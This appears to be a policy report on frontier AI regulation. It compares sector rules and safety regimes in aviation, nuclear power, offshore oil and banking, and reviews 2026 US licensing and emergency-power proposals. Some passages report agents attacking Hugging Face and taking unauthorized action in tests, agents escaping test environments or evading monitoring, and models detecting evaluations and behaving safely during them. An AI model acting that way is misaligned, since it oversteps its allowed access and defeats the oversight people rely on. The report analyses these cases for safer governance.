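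Sector regulators can sometimes oversee their sector's suppliers as well. The UK's Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 lets the Treasury designate a company whose services are critical to the financial system, and financial regulators can then oversee those services. An AI developer could in principle qualify. But the regulators would still be concerned with financial stability, so a flaw that mattered only to hospitals would be outside their remit.

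Somebody also has to combine reports from different sectors. Suppose five hospitals, three banks and a water company each notice the same odd behaviour in a model and report it to their own regulators. Each regulator might dismiss it as a minor fault, though the nine reports together would point to a serious defect. Schwab and colleagues found no body in any of the twenty jurisdictions responsible for combining such reports. A central incident office could do this without taking over the sector regulators' other work.

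### When no regulator covers the harm

When a sector's rule is applied to AI, it still covers only the events it was written for. A data protection authority expects reports of data breaches, a telecoms regulator expects reports of outages, and a financial intelligence unit expects reports of suspicious transactions. Schwab and colleagues point out that a serious AI failure might involve none of these, so no one would have to report it.

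Regulators can fix some of these gaps by changing what triggers a report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to report suspicions that arise from the use of generative AI or deepfakes. India's cybersecurity agency lists AI-assisted attacks among the events that firms must report within six hours. Under South Korea's guidance for financial firms, a concern that an incident may happen is enough to justify a report, which could catch near misses.

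Sector-specific rules work only where a suitable regulator exists. Under US law, whether a product is a medical device depends on the use its maker intends, so an AI system sold for diagnosis is one, but a general chat assistant that people ask about chest pain may not be. An AI agent that operates across many websites presents a similar problem, because the websites' owners may have no safety regulator in common. If legislators assign each new harm to an agency as it appears, they have to wait until someone recognizes the harm, which is a poor approach to harms that would be disastrous even once.

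### Loss of control before any sale

Sector rules are hardest to apply when a model does harm while its developer is still training or testing it. The model has no patients, borrowers or customers yet, so no sector regulator has a reason to be involved. This was true of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The same month, the UK AI Security Institute described its own tests. Schwab and colleagues report that agents in those tests took unauthorized action against real systems or people 19 times across ten runs.

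Rules for potential victims can reduce the damage. Well-defended company computers are harder for an escaped agent to break into, as they are for a criminal. But the victims can't control how securely a developer isolates its tests, how it monitors its agents or when it stops an experiment. If regulators follow the sector-specific method and give the duty to whoever controls the points where the harm could be stopped, the duty falls on the developer. Frontier AI development then becomes a sector that needs its own rules, as banking does.

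Ball and Ramakrishnan reach a similar conclusion from the weaknesses of other approaches. They argue that a company's wider activities can make a model dangerous even if it seems safe by itself. For example, a developer might have a highly capable agent without sensitive knowledge of biology and a much weaker model with that knowledge. Testing each separately might reveal little cause for concern, but together they could be dangerous. Hundreds of small models working in parallel might also do what a single large one can't. A rule for the whole company can cover these combinations.

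Ball and Ramakrishnan think companies are easier for regulators to keep track of than models or uses. Developers constantly modify and combine their models, so a law that requires a report on every "new model" has to define when a model is new. They would have developers report on dangerous abilities at regular intervals, and also whenever they make a major decision likely to increase the risk. The law would apply even if a developer had found nothing dangerous, because otherwise developers would have a reason not to look.

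A developer might try to stay below Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion spending threshold by splitting its research budget among several subsidiaries. They reply that banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that the split would be obvious because there are so few frontier developers. This is persuasive for existing large developers, but less so for one that finds a much cheaper way to build a powerful model.

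They also argue that if every business needs a risk plan before it tries an AI tool, senior managers will tend to take over the decision, and employees will have less freedom to discover good uses. This is a fair criticism of broad horizontal rules on use, such as the failed Texas bill. It applies less to screening DNA orders or limiting an acne prescriber to a short list of drugs, because those rules affect few people and target a specific danger.

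Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a range of rules for companies, from disclosure to the continuous inspections and operating licences used in nuclear power, but don't settle how strict the rules should be. They also don't want these rules to replace all others. A bank can still need its regulator's advice on patching even if the government closely supervises every frontier developer.

### Preparing society for capable models

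Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more emphasis on the world outside the developers. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and capable models to remain widely available. They also think the speed at which people and organizations change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than the technology will. They therefore conclude that aligning models with human intentions and restricting their spread can be only part of the defence. They argue that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is the most neglected part today and must become central.

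The argument doesn't depend on thinking AI is harmless or overrated. Kapoor and colleagues criticize both people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. They accept that slow clinical trials may limit the benefits of AI-discovered drugs, and ask how to make testing faster. By the same reasoning, sector regulators may need substantial reform before they can do the work the sector-specific approach assigns them. The US banking agencies' decision to leave generative AI out of their guidance suggests the same.

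An earlier paper, *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), divides the defences into those that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy its effects. For a cyberattack on a power grid, these might mean deterring the attacker, securing the grid's computers and restoring power quickly. It argues for adaptation on the grounds that controlling how AI develops and spreads becomes less feasible as more developers can build advanced systems, and that such controls block beneficial uses as well as harmful ones.

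This is an important advantage over regulating the biggest developers, which does little once dangerous capabilities spread to other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves say that such a spread would amply justify massive investment in protecting critical infrastructure. They add that this protection would probably rely on frontier models, so the question of how to regulate those models' developers would remain.

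Resilience works better against some harms than others. A bank can recover its records from backups after an attack, but deaths in a pandemic before a vaccine is ready can't be reversed. Defences also take time to build, and many of their benefits go to people who don't pay for them, so governments would probably have to fund some of them or make them compulsory. Kapoor and colleagues, who published their argument to announce a new research organization, state priorities but don't measure how much risk such defences would remove.

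Defenders also need to know what the next model will be able to do before attackers get it. With that warning, a DNA supplier can update its screening and a bank can speed up its patching. Until the model is released, its developer usually knows the most about its capabilities. Requiring developers to share dangerous findings early with the relevant sector regulators would therefore make the sector rules more useful, even if the requirement gave nobody the power to stop a release.

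## Lessons from aviation, nuclear power, offshore oil and banking

If governments regulate frontier AI development as its own sector, they can copy rules from older sectors. Aviation, nuclear power, offshore oil and banking all combine some form of government permission with a duty on companies to manage their own risk. Each has also had a disaster that exposed a weakness in its rules.

### One in a billion

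In the United States, a manufacturer can't put a new airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies the design, which in effect licenses the product. The manufacturer must follow design rules, pass performance tests and analyse how the aircraft's systems could fail. Some requirements apply regardless of probability. Touzet and colleagues note, for example, that an airliner must still be able to climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off.

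The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) applies separately to each failure that could cause a fatal accident, such as the loss of all flight controls. FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) traces the figure to British regulators' work on Concorde in the 1960s. They reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Severe accidents happen about once per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
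2. About 10% of them result from the design of the aircraft's systems, so the limit for all such accidents should be 10⁻⁷.
3. An aircraft has at most 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so each can have a hundredth of that, or 10⁻⁹.

The regulators assumed the figure of 100 because adding up every hazard on an aircraft was impractical. The FAA has kept the limit because aircraft designed to meet it have had an acceptable safety record, but it doesn't treat the limit as a target for the accident rate.

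Testing can't confirm such a low failure rate, and the same problem applies to rare failures in AI. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculate that a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

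Manufacturers instead measure the parts and calculate the risk for the whole. Suppose an airliner loses control only if all three of its hydraulic systems fail in the same hour. Tests and service records show that each system fails about once in 10,000 hours, which is common enough to measure. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻¹² per hour,

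a thousand times better than the limit. But if one in every 1,000 failures of the first system also disables the other two, the rate is at least 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷, a hundred times worse than the limit. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 burst in flight and the debris disabled all three hydraulic systems. The crew managed a crash landing in Iowa, but 112 of the 296 people aboard died.

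Because independence matters so much, the FAA doesn't rely on the calculation alone. With rare exceptions, it doesn't allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however improbable, and it requires analysts to look for common causes that could disable several systems together. A calculated rate below 10⁻⁹ isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. The FAA also doesn't consider it feasible to quantify pilots' errors.

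Software is harder to fit into this scheme. It doesn't wear out, so its faults are there from the start, and identical copies fail together when they receive the same input. Butler and Finelli argue that even separately written programs can't be assumed to fail independently, because proving it would take the same impossible amount of testing. Aviation regulators therefore control software largely through the development process. The manufacturer writes down what the program must do, tests it against those requirements, and follows stricter procedures where a failure would be more serious. This resembles a management duty, although the manufacturer must still get the aircraft certified.

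*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes applying aviation's numerical limits to AI. A regulator would set an acceptable failure probability for a defined range of inputs, and a statistical tool would make small random changes to test inputs to estimate how often the model fails. The tool avoids billions of tests by assuming that certain scores follow a normal (bell-curve) distribution. Its estimates came within 1% of exact answers on small networks of about 300 neurons, but Levy and Perl acknowledge that the assumption doesn't always hold. The tool also doesn't measure resistance to deliberate attacks, so it suits a car's automatic brakes much better than a frontier model that criminals will try to misuse.

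### Safety management at airlines

Certification covers the aircraft, but many accidents also involve problems with training, maintenance or communication. From the late 1990s, aviation authorities increasingly asked companies to look for such hazards themselves. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, published its first manual on safety management in 2006 and made safety management systems an international standard in 2013.

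An airline with such a system collects reports from its crews and data from its flights, judges which hazards matter most, makes changes and checks whether they worked. For example, if flight data show that pilots often approach one airport too fast, the airline might change the approach procedure and then see whether speeds fall. Thousands of ordinary flights provide evidence, so the airline doesn't have to wait for a crash.

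It is hard to say how much these systems have improved safety. The Senate Commerce Committee cites an FAA figure that US deaths per 100 million airline passengers fell by 95% in the 20 years before 2018. But the FAA's deadline for large US airlines to have a full safety management system was 2018, so the requirement can't explain most of that fall. Some airlines had adopted the systems voluntarily, and aircraft, pilot training and air traffic control were improving too.

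### Boeing checks its own aircraft

In October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed into the sea off Indonesia. Less than five months later, another MAX crashed in Ethiopia. The two accidents killed all 346 people aboard. In both cases a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down, and the pilots couldn't overcome it.

MCAS could crash a Boeing 737 MAX if one sensor failed, which seems to break the FAA's rule on single failures. The strictest requirements didn't apply, however, because Boeing underestimated the severity of an unwanted MCAS activation. It hadn't classified one as catastrophic because it assumed pilots would recognize the problem and respond within seconds. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), one of Boeing's own test pilots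 had taken about ten seconds in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. An AI developer could similarly avoid its strongest safeguards by judging that a model falls just below a danger threshold.

Boeing did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX itself. US law lets the FAA delegate checks to a manufacturer's employees, who know the product well and act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. In a company survey that month, 39% of the employees acting for the FAA said they had experienced undue pressure. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several cases in which these employees didn't pass on important safety information, because no rule required them to.

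Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, but the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General reached similar conclusions about independence. It found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established certification process, yet the FAA didn't fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. AINonline's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) reports that Boeing didn't submit documents about changes to MCAS and that key FAA engineers were unaware of them.

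The FAA has delegated checks for more than 50 years, including the decades in which flying became much safer, so delegation alone doesn't explain the 737 MAX crashes. In 2018, four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft. Delegation was meant to leave familiar, low-risk designs to the manufacturers so that the FAA could concentrate on new and safety-critical ones. But the FAA gave up close involvement in MCAS, a new and safety-critical feature that it should have examined.

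Boeing's promise to introduce a management system didn't prevent the MAX crashes either. In a settlement that took effect in January 2016, the company agreed to pay $12 million and adopt a safety management plan, among other measures, to resolve a series of FAA enforcement cases. The FAA certified the MAX 14 months later. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that tightened control of delegation and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

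Levy and Perl write that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under aviation's main software standard. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes don't necessarily contradict this, because the aircraft's MCAS software responded to false sensor data much as its designers intended. Reliable software can still make an aircraft unsafe if its designers misjudge the sensors and pilots it depends on. A regulator that only tested whether an AI model followed its developer's specification could miss the same kind of mistake.

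### Nuclear licences and inspection by rivals

A US nuclear plant can't run without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also stations inspectors at the plants. The applicant has to show that the reactor would survive a set of severe accidents, such as a break in a large cooling pipe, even if an important safety device failed at the same time. This test gives a clear pass or fail, but it covers only the listed accidents.

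A government-sponsored study in 1975 added probabilistic risk assessment. Analysts start with an event, such as a leak, and draw branches for whether each safety system works or fails. They then estimate the probability of each branch. Suppose a leak happens once in 1,000 reactor-years, the emergency pumps fail one time in 100, and operators then fail to find another source of water one time in ten. That sequence would damage the core about once in a million reactor-years. A full assessment covers thousands of sequences and can also estimate the chance of a radioactive release and the harm to people nearby. Nuclear analysts assign probabilities to human error, which the FAA does not do.

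The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania showed the value of the probabilistic method. A relief valve stuck open, and a misleading indicator in the control room led operators to believe it had closed. They reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and part of the core melted. The damage came from a combination of smaller faults and errors, not from a large pipe breaking. Touzet and colleagues say the older approach had struggled to predict such combinations, while the probabilistic method could model them well.

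Operators at Three Mile Island could also have learned from a near miss at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where a similar valve stuck open in 1977 and staff caught the problem in time, but the lesson never reached them. Within months of the accident, the industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to share such information and inspect every US plant. Its teams include experienced staff from other companies, who can recognize bad practice that an outsider might miss. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and a poor rating can raise a plant's insurance premiums.

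The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations can't close a plant, and it criticized the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting its owner to fix the problems. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer inspection therefore seems to work best when companies know that a regulator can act if they ignore the inspectors.

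The success of peer inspection may also depend on how an industry makes money. When INPO began, most US electricity companies were regional monopolies, so they lost little by helping one another, and they all feared that another accident would turn the public against nuclear power. AI developers may share that fear, but they compete for the same customers. An inspector from a rival company could learn valuable secrets, so an AI version of INPO might need to employ its own inspectors and restrict what they could disclose.

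AI proposals have borrowed other parts of nuclear regulation. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes proposals to require developers to prove that risks stay below set thresholds, to learn from incident reports, and to copy nuclear liability law. Nuclear liability law often makes the plant's operator responsible for an accident, caps what the operator must pay, and requires insurance. A similar law for AI would settle in advance whom victims could sue, but a cap could weaken the developer's incentive to take care.

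### Offshore oil after Piper Alpha

On July 6, 1988, workers on the Piper Alpha platform in the British North Sea started a pump without knowing that another crew had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into the connected pipelines, which fed the fire. The disaster killed 167 people.

Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, concluded that detailed safety rules weren't enough. The government department that enforced them was also responsible for promoting oil production. On his recommendation, the government moved enforcement to the Health and Safety Executive and required the operator of every installation to submit a safety case. Britain had formally introduced safety cases into nuclear regulation in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues.

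In Britain, an offshore safety case has to identify what could cause a major accident and show that the operator has reduced the risk as far as reasonably practicable. That means adding precautions until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The operator can't run the installation until the regulator accepts the case. Britain thus combined a management duty with a form of licensing, and kept some specific requirements, such as those for evacuation.

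The evidence on the safety case's effect is encouraging but weak. The regulator's records show that large oil and gas leaks became much less common over the next two decades. But production was also falling, technology was improving, and companies had set their own targets for reducing leaks, so the safety case can't account for the whole decline.

Britain hasn't had another offshore disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but this is only limited evidence that the risk has fallen. There was one such disaster in the two decades or so of British offshore production up to 1988. If the underlying rate was one every 20 years and hadn't changed, the chance of none in the 33 years from 1993 to 2026 would be e^(−1.65), or about 19%.

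A safety case that was sound when the regulator accepted it may also be wrong a few years later because the company hasn't maintained its equipment. In 2003, a gas leak killed two workers on Shell's Brent Bravo platform. The Health and Safety Executive then spent three years inspecting nearly 100 installations and found widespread weaknesses in how companies maintained the equipment meant to prevent major accidents. The documents for AI models that are also called safety cases could go out of date much faster.

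### Banks that measured their own risk

Banking shows most clearly the danger of letting companies calculate the risk that determines how strictly they are regulated. Regulators require banks to hold capital, mostly money from shareholders, so that losses don't fall on depositors or taxpayers. The first international agreement on capital, reached in 1988 by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, set fixed risk weights for broad types of asset. The weights were crude, and a loan to a solid company needed as much capital as a loan to a weak one. In 1996 the committee let banks use their own models for trading risk if supervisors approved them, and in 2004 it extended this to loans.

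The trading models estimated value at risk, the loss that a bank should exceed on only one day in 100. Supervisors could check this estimate against actual results. Over 250 trading days, losses should exceed an accurate estimate on two or three days, and a bank with more than four such days could face a higher capital requirement. AI regulators have no equivalent check for catastrophic risk. Even in banking, value at risk did not measure how large the loss would be on the worst day, and many models used data from calm years. When the US housing market fell in 2007 and 2008, assets that had seemed unrelated lost value together, much as the DC-10's supposedly independent hydraulic systems had failed together.

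Another weakness is that a firm's models can estimate one risk well but miss the one that brings it down, as happened at the British mortgage lender Northern Rock. In June 2007, its supervisor approved its use of internal models, which sharply reduced the capital it needed. The next month, it announced a 30% increase in its interim dividend. In September, it had to seek emergency support from the Bank of England, and customers queued to withdraw their savings. The models estimated losses on mortgages, but the bank ran into trouble because it relied on short-term borrowing that suddenly dried up.

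Banks also had an incentive to underestimate risk, because lower risk estimates let them hold less capital. The economists Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig later studied German banks and found that the internal estimates used for regulation systematically understated how many borrowers would default. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans covered by these estimates, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than the estimates implied.

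After the crisis, regulators kept the models but added limits that don't depend on them. Suppose a bank has $100 billion in assets, and its models give those assets an average risk weight of 20%. If it must hold capital worth 8% of its risk-weighted assets, it needs $1.6 billion, which a 1.6% fall in the value of its assets would wipe out. The newer leverage ratio requires capital worth at least 3% of total exposures, roughly $3 billion here, regardless of the models' estimates. Regulators also agreed to limit how far internal models can reduce a bank's requirement, and made more use of their own stress tests.

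Touzet and colleagues' proposal for certifying AI models also relies on companies' own risk estimates, though with outside audits. They cite finance as a field where risk modelling has reduced risk, but that claim needs more qualification than they give it after the 2008 financial crisis. Their proposal would probably be safer with an equivalent of the leverage ratio, such as a minimum security standard for every frontier model, however low its developer estimates the risk to be.

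### What AI doesn't have

AI differs from these industries in ways that make their methods harder to copy.

| | Older industries | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure mechanisms** | Engineers can explain how a valve sticks or a wing cracks | Developers can explain only a little of how a model produces its behaviour |
| **Accident data** | Long records of crashes, component failures and loan defaults | Few severe incidents, and attackers who change their methods |
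| **Product cycles** | The MAX, a new version of a 1967 aircraft, took about five years to certify | A developer may release several models in a year |
| **Agreed measures** | Failures per flight hour, frequency of core damage, capital ratios | Test scores with no agreed link to the probability of harm |

The first row probably matters most. An aircraft maker can combine the failure rates of three hydraulic systems because it knows what would make them fail together. An AI developer usually can't rule out that one trick would defeat all of a model's safeguards, so multiplying their failure rates could make the risk look far smaller than it is.

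The older industries didn't always have these advantages. The 1975 Reactor Safety Study, published before Three Mile Island, estimated the risk of accidents that had never happened in a commercial nuclear plant, although it could use data on pumps and valves. Banks had plenty of data, but their products changed quickly and their models performed badly in a crisis. Banking, which has the worst record with self-assessment of the four industries, may also be the closest to AI, because the risk depended on how people behaved and companies had a strong incentive to underestimate it.

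### Does the comparison mislead?

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, including power plants, weapons, arms control and international treaties. Those who wrote about domestic safety regulation were fairly optimistic about adapting existing methods. They recommended that an AI regulator have deep technical expertise, cover development as well as release, and investigate incidents.

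Critics quoted in the review object that AI and nuclear technology are too different. AI is software with uses throughout the economy, private companies lead its development, and experts disagree about its dangers. Governments can also track uranium more easily than copies of a program. These differences seriously weaken proposals to copy the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects countries' nuclear material. They do less to weaken proposals for incident reporting or independent inspectors, which don't depend on AI being similar to nuclear material.

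Hatz answers that researchers often use the comparison without assuming that the technologies are alike. They can draw on nuclear history for concepts to think about rivalry between states, to warn against policies that failed, and to make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. Even finding out that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI can be useful. These are good reasons to study nuclear history, but they don't justify adopting any particular nuclear rule. The review also can't measure how many experts find the comparison useful, because it included only works that used nuclear cases or theories to make recommendations about AI.

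Dobbe (2022) makes a different criticism, based on safety engineering, in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*. He applies the work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer who argues that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Accidents often result from interactions among people, machines and institutions, even when each part does its job. Dobbe therefore thinks a low probability of failure is a poor description of an AI system's safety. He wants designers to identify states that the system must never enter and to build controls around it that still work when the model fails.

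Under this approach, a developer testing an AI agent would assume the agent might try to break out. The developer would ask what the agent could reach, who would notice and whether they could stop it in time. They wouldn't need to know the probability of an escape to see that an unmonitored internet connection was dangerous. Regulators would still have to decide how much protection is enough, and constraints alone don't settle that. For this reason, nuclear and aviation regulators use both probabilities and fixed requirements.

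Comparisons with other industries are most misleading when they invoke an industry's reputation without using its methods. Feakins and colleagues argue that the use of safety cases in nuclear power and aerospace does not justify using them for AI if the AI version omits the techniques those industries rely on. Similarly, a 10⁻⁹ failure target for a chatbot would sound rigorous even though nobody could do the component analysis that supports the number for an aircraft.

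### Lessons that don't depend on the technology

Lessons about how companies and regulators behave are more likely to apply to AI than lessons about a particular technology. The FAA failed over the MAX because it relied on people whose employer had a deadline and lost track of a design change. An AI regulator could reduce the same risk by having its own experts examine new and dangerous capabilities, and by requiring developers to report major changes to a model or its safeguards.

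Banking's lesson about self-assessment also applies to AI. If a lower risk estimate lets a company spend less or release a product sooner, someone else should check the estimate, and some protections should apply whatever the estimate is. Developers would rightly object that fixed protections are wasteful for models that turn out to be harmless, as extra capital is for a safe bank. Regulators would have to keep the fixed requirements modest enough for the waste to be justified.

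Companies can also learn from near misses before they fully understand the technology. Staff at Davis-Besse didn't need a complete risk model to warn other operators about a stuck valve. AI developers could share reports of agents that evade monitoring or leave a test environment, even if nobody can yet explain why. As one of the papers in Hatz's review recommends, developers should decide beforehand which events they will report, since a company has a strong incentive during an embarrassing incident to decide that it doesn't need to be reported.

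## Licensing and government power to block a model

Companies in aviation, nuclear power and offshore oil need government permission before they start operating. No US law requires this for a frontier model, but during 2026 Congress and the White House considered several forms of direct control, and federal officials improvised another.

### Five kinds of control

Government powers to stop a model differ in when officials act and in what happens if officials do nothing, though people often call any such power "licensing."

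| Control | What it means | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Licence to develop** | The company needs permission before it trains a model | Training can't start |
| **Approval before release** | The company may train a model but needs permission to release it | The model stays inside the company |
| **Mandatory testing without a veto** | Officials test the model before release, and the company decides what to do | The release goes ahead after any waiting period |
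| **Emergency power to suspend** | Officials can halt a model that presents a serious danger | The model stays in use |
| **Ban** | The law forbids a type of model | The model stays illegal |

The last column matters because a new agency will probably be short of staff. A backlog delays safe models under an approval system and leaves dangerous ones in use under an emergency system.

Approval before release would also come too late to prevent harm during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A development licence could have set conditions on how OpenAI isolated its tests, and an emergency power that covered models in internal use could have stopped the agents.

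Registration resembles licensing but gives officials much less control. Under the FRONTIER Act, a large developer couldn't develop or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. The bill's text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires the company only to provide its names, addresses, owners and contacts and pay a fee, and nobody would judge whether the model was safe.

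### From SB 1047 to the ban bill

In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain scale of capabilities. Most of the main US proposals since then have been weaker.

California's SB 1047 would not have required developers to get government permission to train or release a model. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down. The bill would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, and the attorney general could have asked a court to stop a violation. In his veto message, Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

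President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. He had postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). The order directed agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

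*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order's text in the Federal Register, states that nothing in that section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. On paper, this makes the order weaker than any control in the table. It is also narrow, because the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered". A model that could help someone make a biological virus but was poor at hacking might not qualify.

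On the same day, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed mandatory testing without a government veto. CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but the developer would make the final decision and publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

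Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, points out that this requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity to evaluate models (Khan 2026, in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). If each evaluation takes a team 30 days and CAISI has two teams, it can finish about 24 evaluations a year. If five developers each submit six models a year, at least six of those 30 models will be released without a finished evaluation. OpenAI proposes starting the requirement only once CAISI has enough expertise and staff, which would reduce this problem but leave no requirement in the meantime.

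Anthropic published a stronger proposal eight days later. In its framework, Anthropic (2026) sets out options for a government agency with power to act against a developer in four situations:

- The developer hasn't completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's own risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards.

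The agency could seek fines, stop the developer from deploying further models until it corrected the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. Khan compares this to the testing of aircraft, although an airliner can't carry passengers until the FAA certifies it, while a release under Anthropic's framework would go ahead unless the agency found a violation. One of the optional limits on the agency would also bar it from acting on its own assessment of risk, so it couldn't block a model if a qualified evaluator had enough access and found no significant danger.

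Both companies would have to follow the rules they propose, and neither asks for a system in which it must wait for permission.

According to Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency power to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order, based on a preliminary determination, would expire after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and expire after 90 days unless renewed with a new finding. The two orders in sequence could therefore stop a model for up to 135 days without a renewal.

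The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Defying an order could cost up to $10 million a day. A model that earned more than that would still be profitable to run, so the bill's criminal penalties for wilful violations may be the stronger deterrent. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* argues that the bill would let the government see a lot but act only on large events. This limit results from the high bar for emergency orders, which also protects developers from casual use of the power.

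The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give a similar power to a different department. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it if a system could cause catastrophic harm (Office of Rep. Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Defying an order would cost up to $20 million a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. As written, the bill conflicts with the FRONTIER Act, which would make its own emergency orders the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.

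In September 2026, Senate negotiators were considering a broader power. Their draft would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe and let companies challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report. Developers would also have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The negotiators, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text or settled how much power the government would have. The draft would amount to approval before release if developers had to wait for a decision, but would be closer to Anthropic's framework if they could go ahead unless officials objected.

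The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes furthest but has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Under a ban, officials don't have to judge models one at a time, but the law must define in advance what it forbids. Reason argued in *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) that the bill's definitions cover existing systems. Casar has since made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

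### The argument for approval before release

The case for making developers wait for permission has three premises:

1. Some harms from a frontier model can't be undone.
2. Penalties after the event deter developers too little.
3. A regulator can judge before release whether a model is safe enough.

The first premise is true of a pandemic and of any model with published weights, because people who have downloaded the weights can keep them. It is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's servers. When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict two models in June 2026, the company shut off access for everyone the same evening. A quick shutdown limits further harm but can't undo what users have already done.

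The second premise follows from the limit on how much a company can lose. Suppose a release would earn a developer $5 billion but carries a 0.1% chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion, twice the developer's gain. But if the developer is worth $500 billion, it can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $500 million, a tenth of its gain. It would expect to profit from releasing the model even if a court was certain to hold it responsible for the disaster. The state laws' fines of $1 million to $3 million would barely change the calculation.

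A government could instead punish unsafe conduct before it causes a disaster. Anthropic proposes penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations. Early punishment would deter developers better than waiting for a catastrophe, but someone would still have to recognize that a release was unsafe.

Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether a regulator can judge safety in advance. A safety test need not be very accurate to be useful. Suppose 10 out of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones but wrongly fails 5% of the safe ones. The regulator would block 8 dangerous models and about 50 safe ones, and let 2 dangerous ones through. Leaving aside the burden of reviewing and delaying the rest, the test would be worthwhile if one dangerous release did more than about six times as much harm as wrongly blocking a safe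 model, which a catastrophe easily would.

Nobody knows whether the test catches 80% of dangerous models or 8%. A medical laboratory can check its test on patients known to have the disease, but there is no collection of models known to cause catastrophes. If a dangerous model can detect the test and behave safely during it, the true figure could be close to zero.

### Missing tests

The Foundation for American Innovation, Dean Ball's think tank, published *What Should Be Done* in June 2026, while the government was holding back models. The paper objects that nobody, apparently including the administration, knew what a developer had to do before officials would be comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos. Khan adds that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or AI's ability to speed up its own development, although OpenAI's proposal relies on evaluating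 both.

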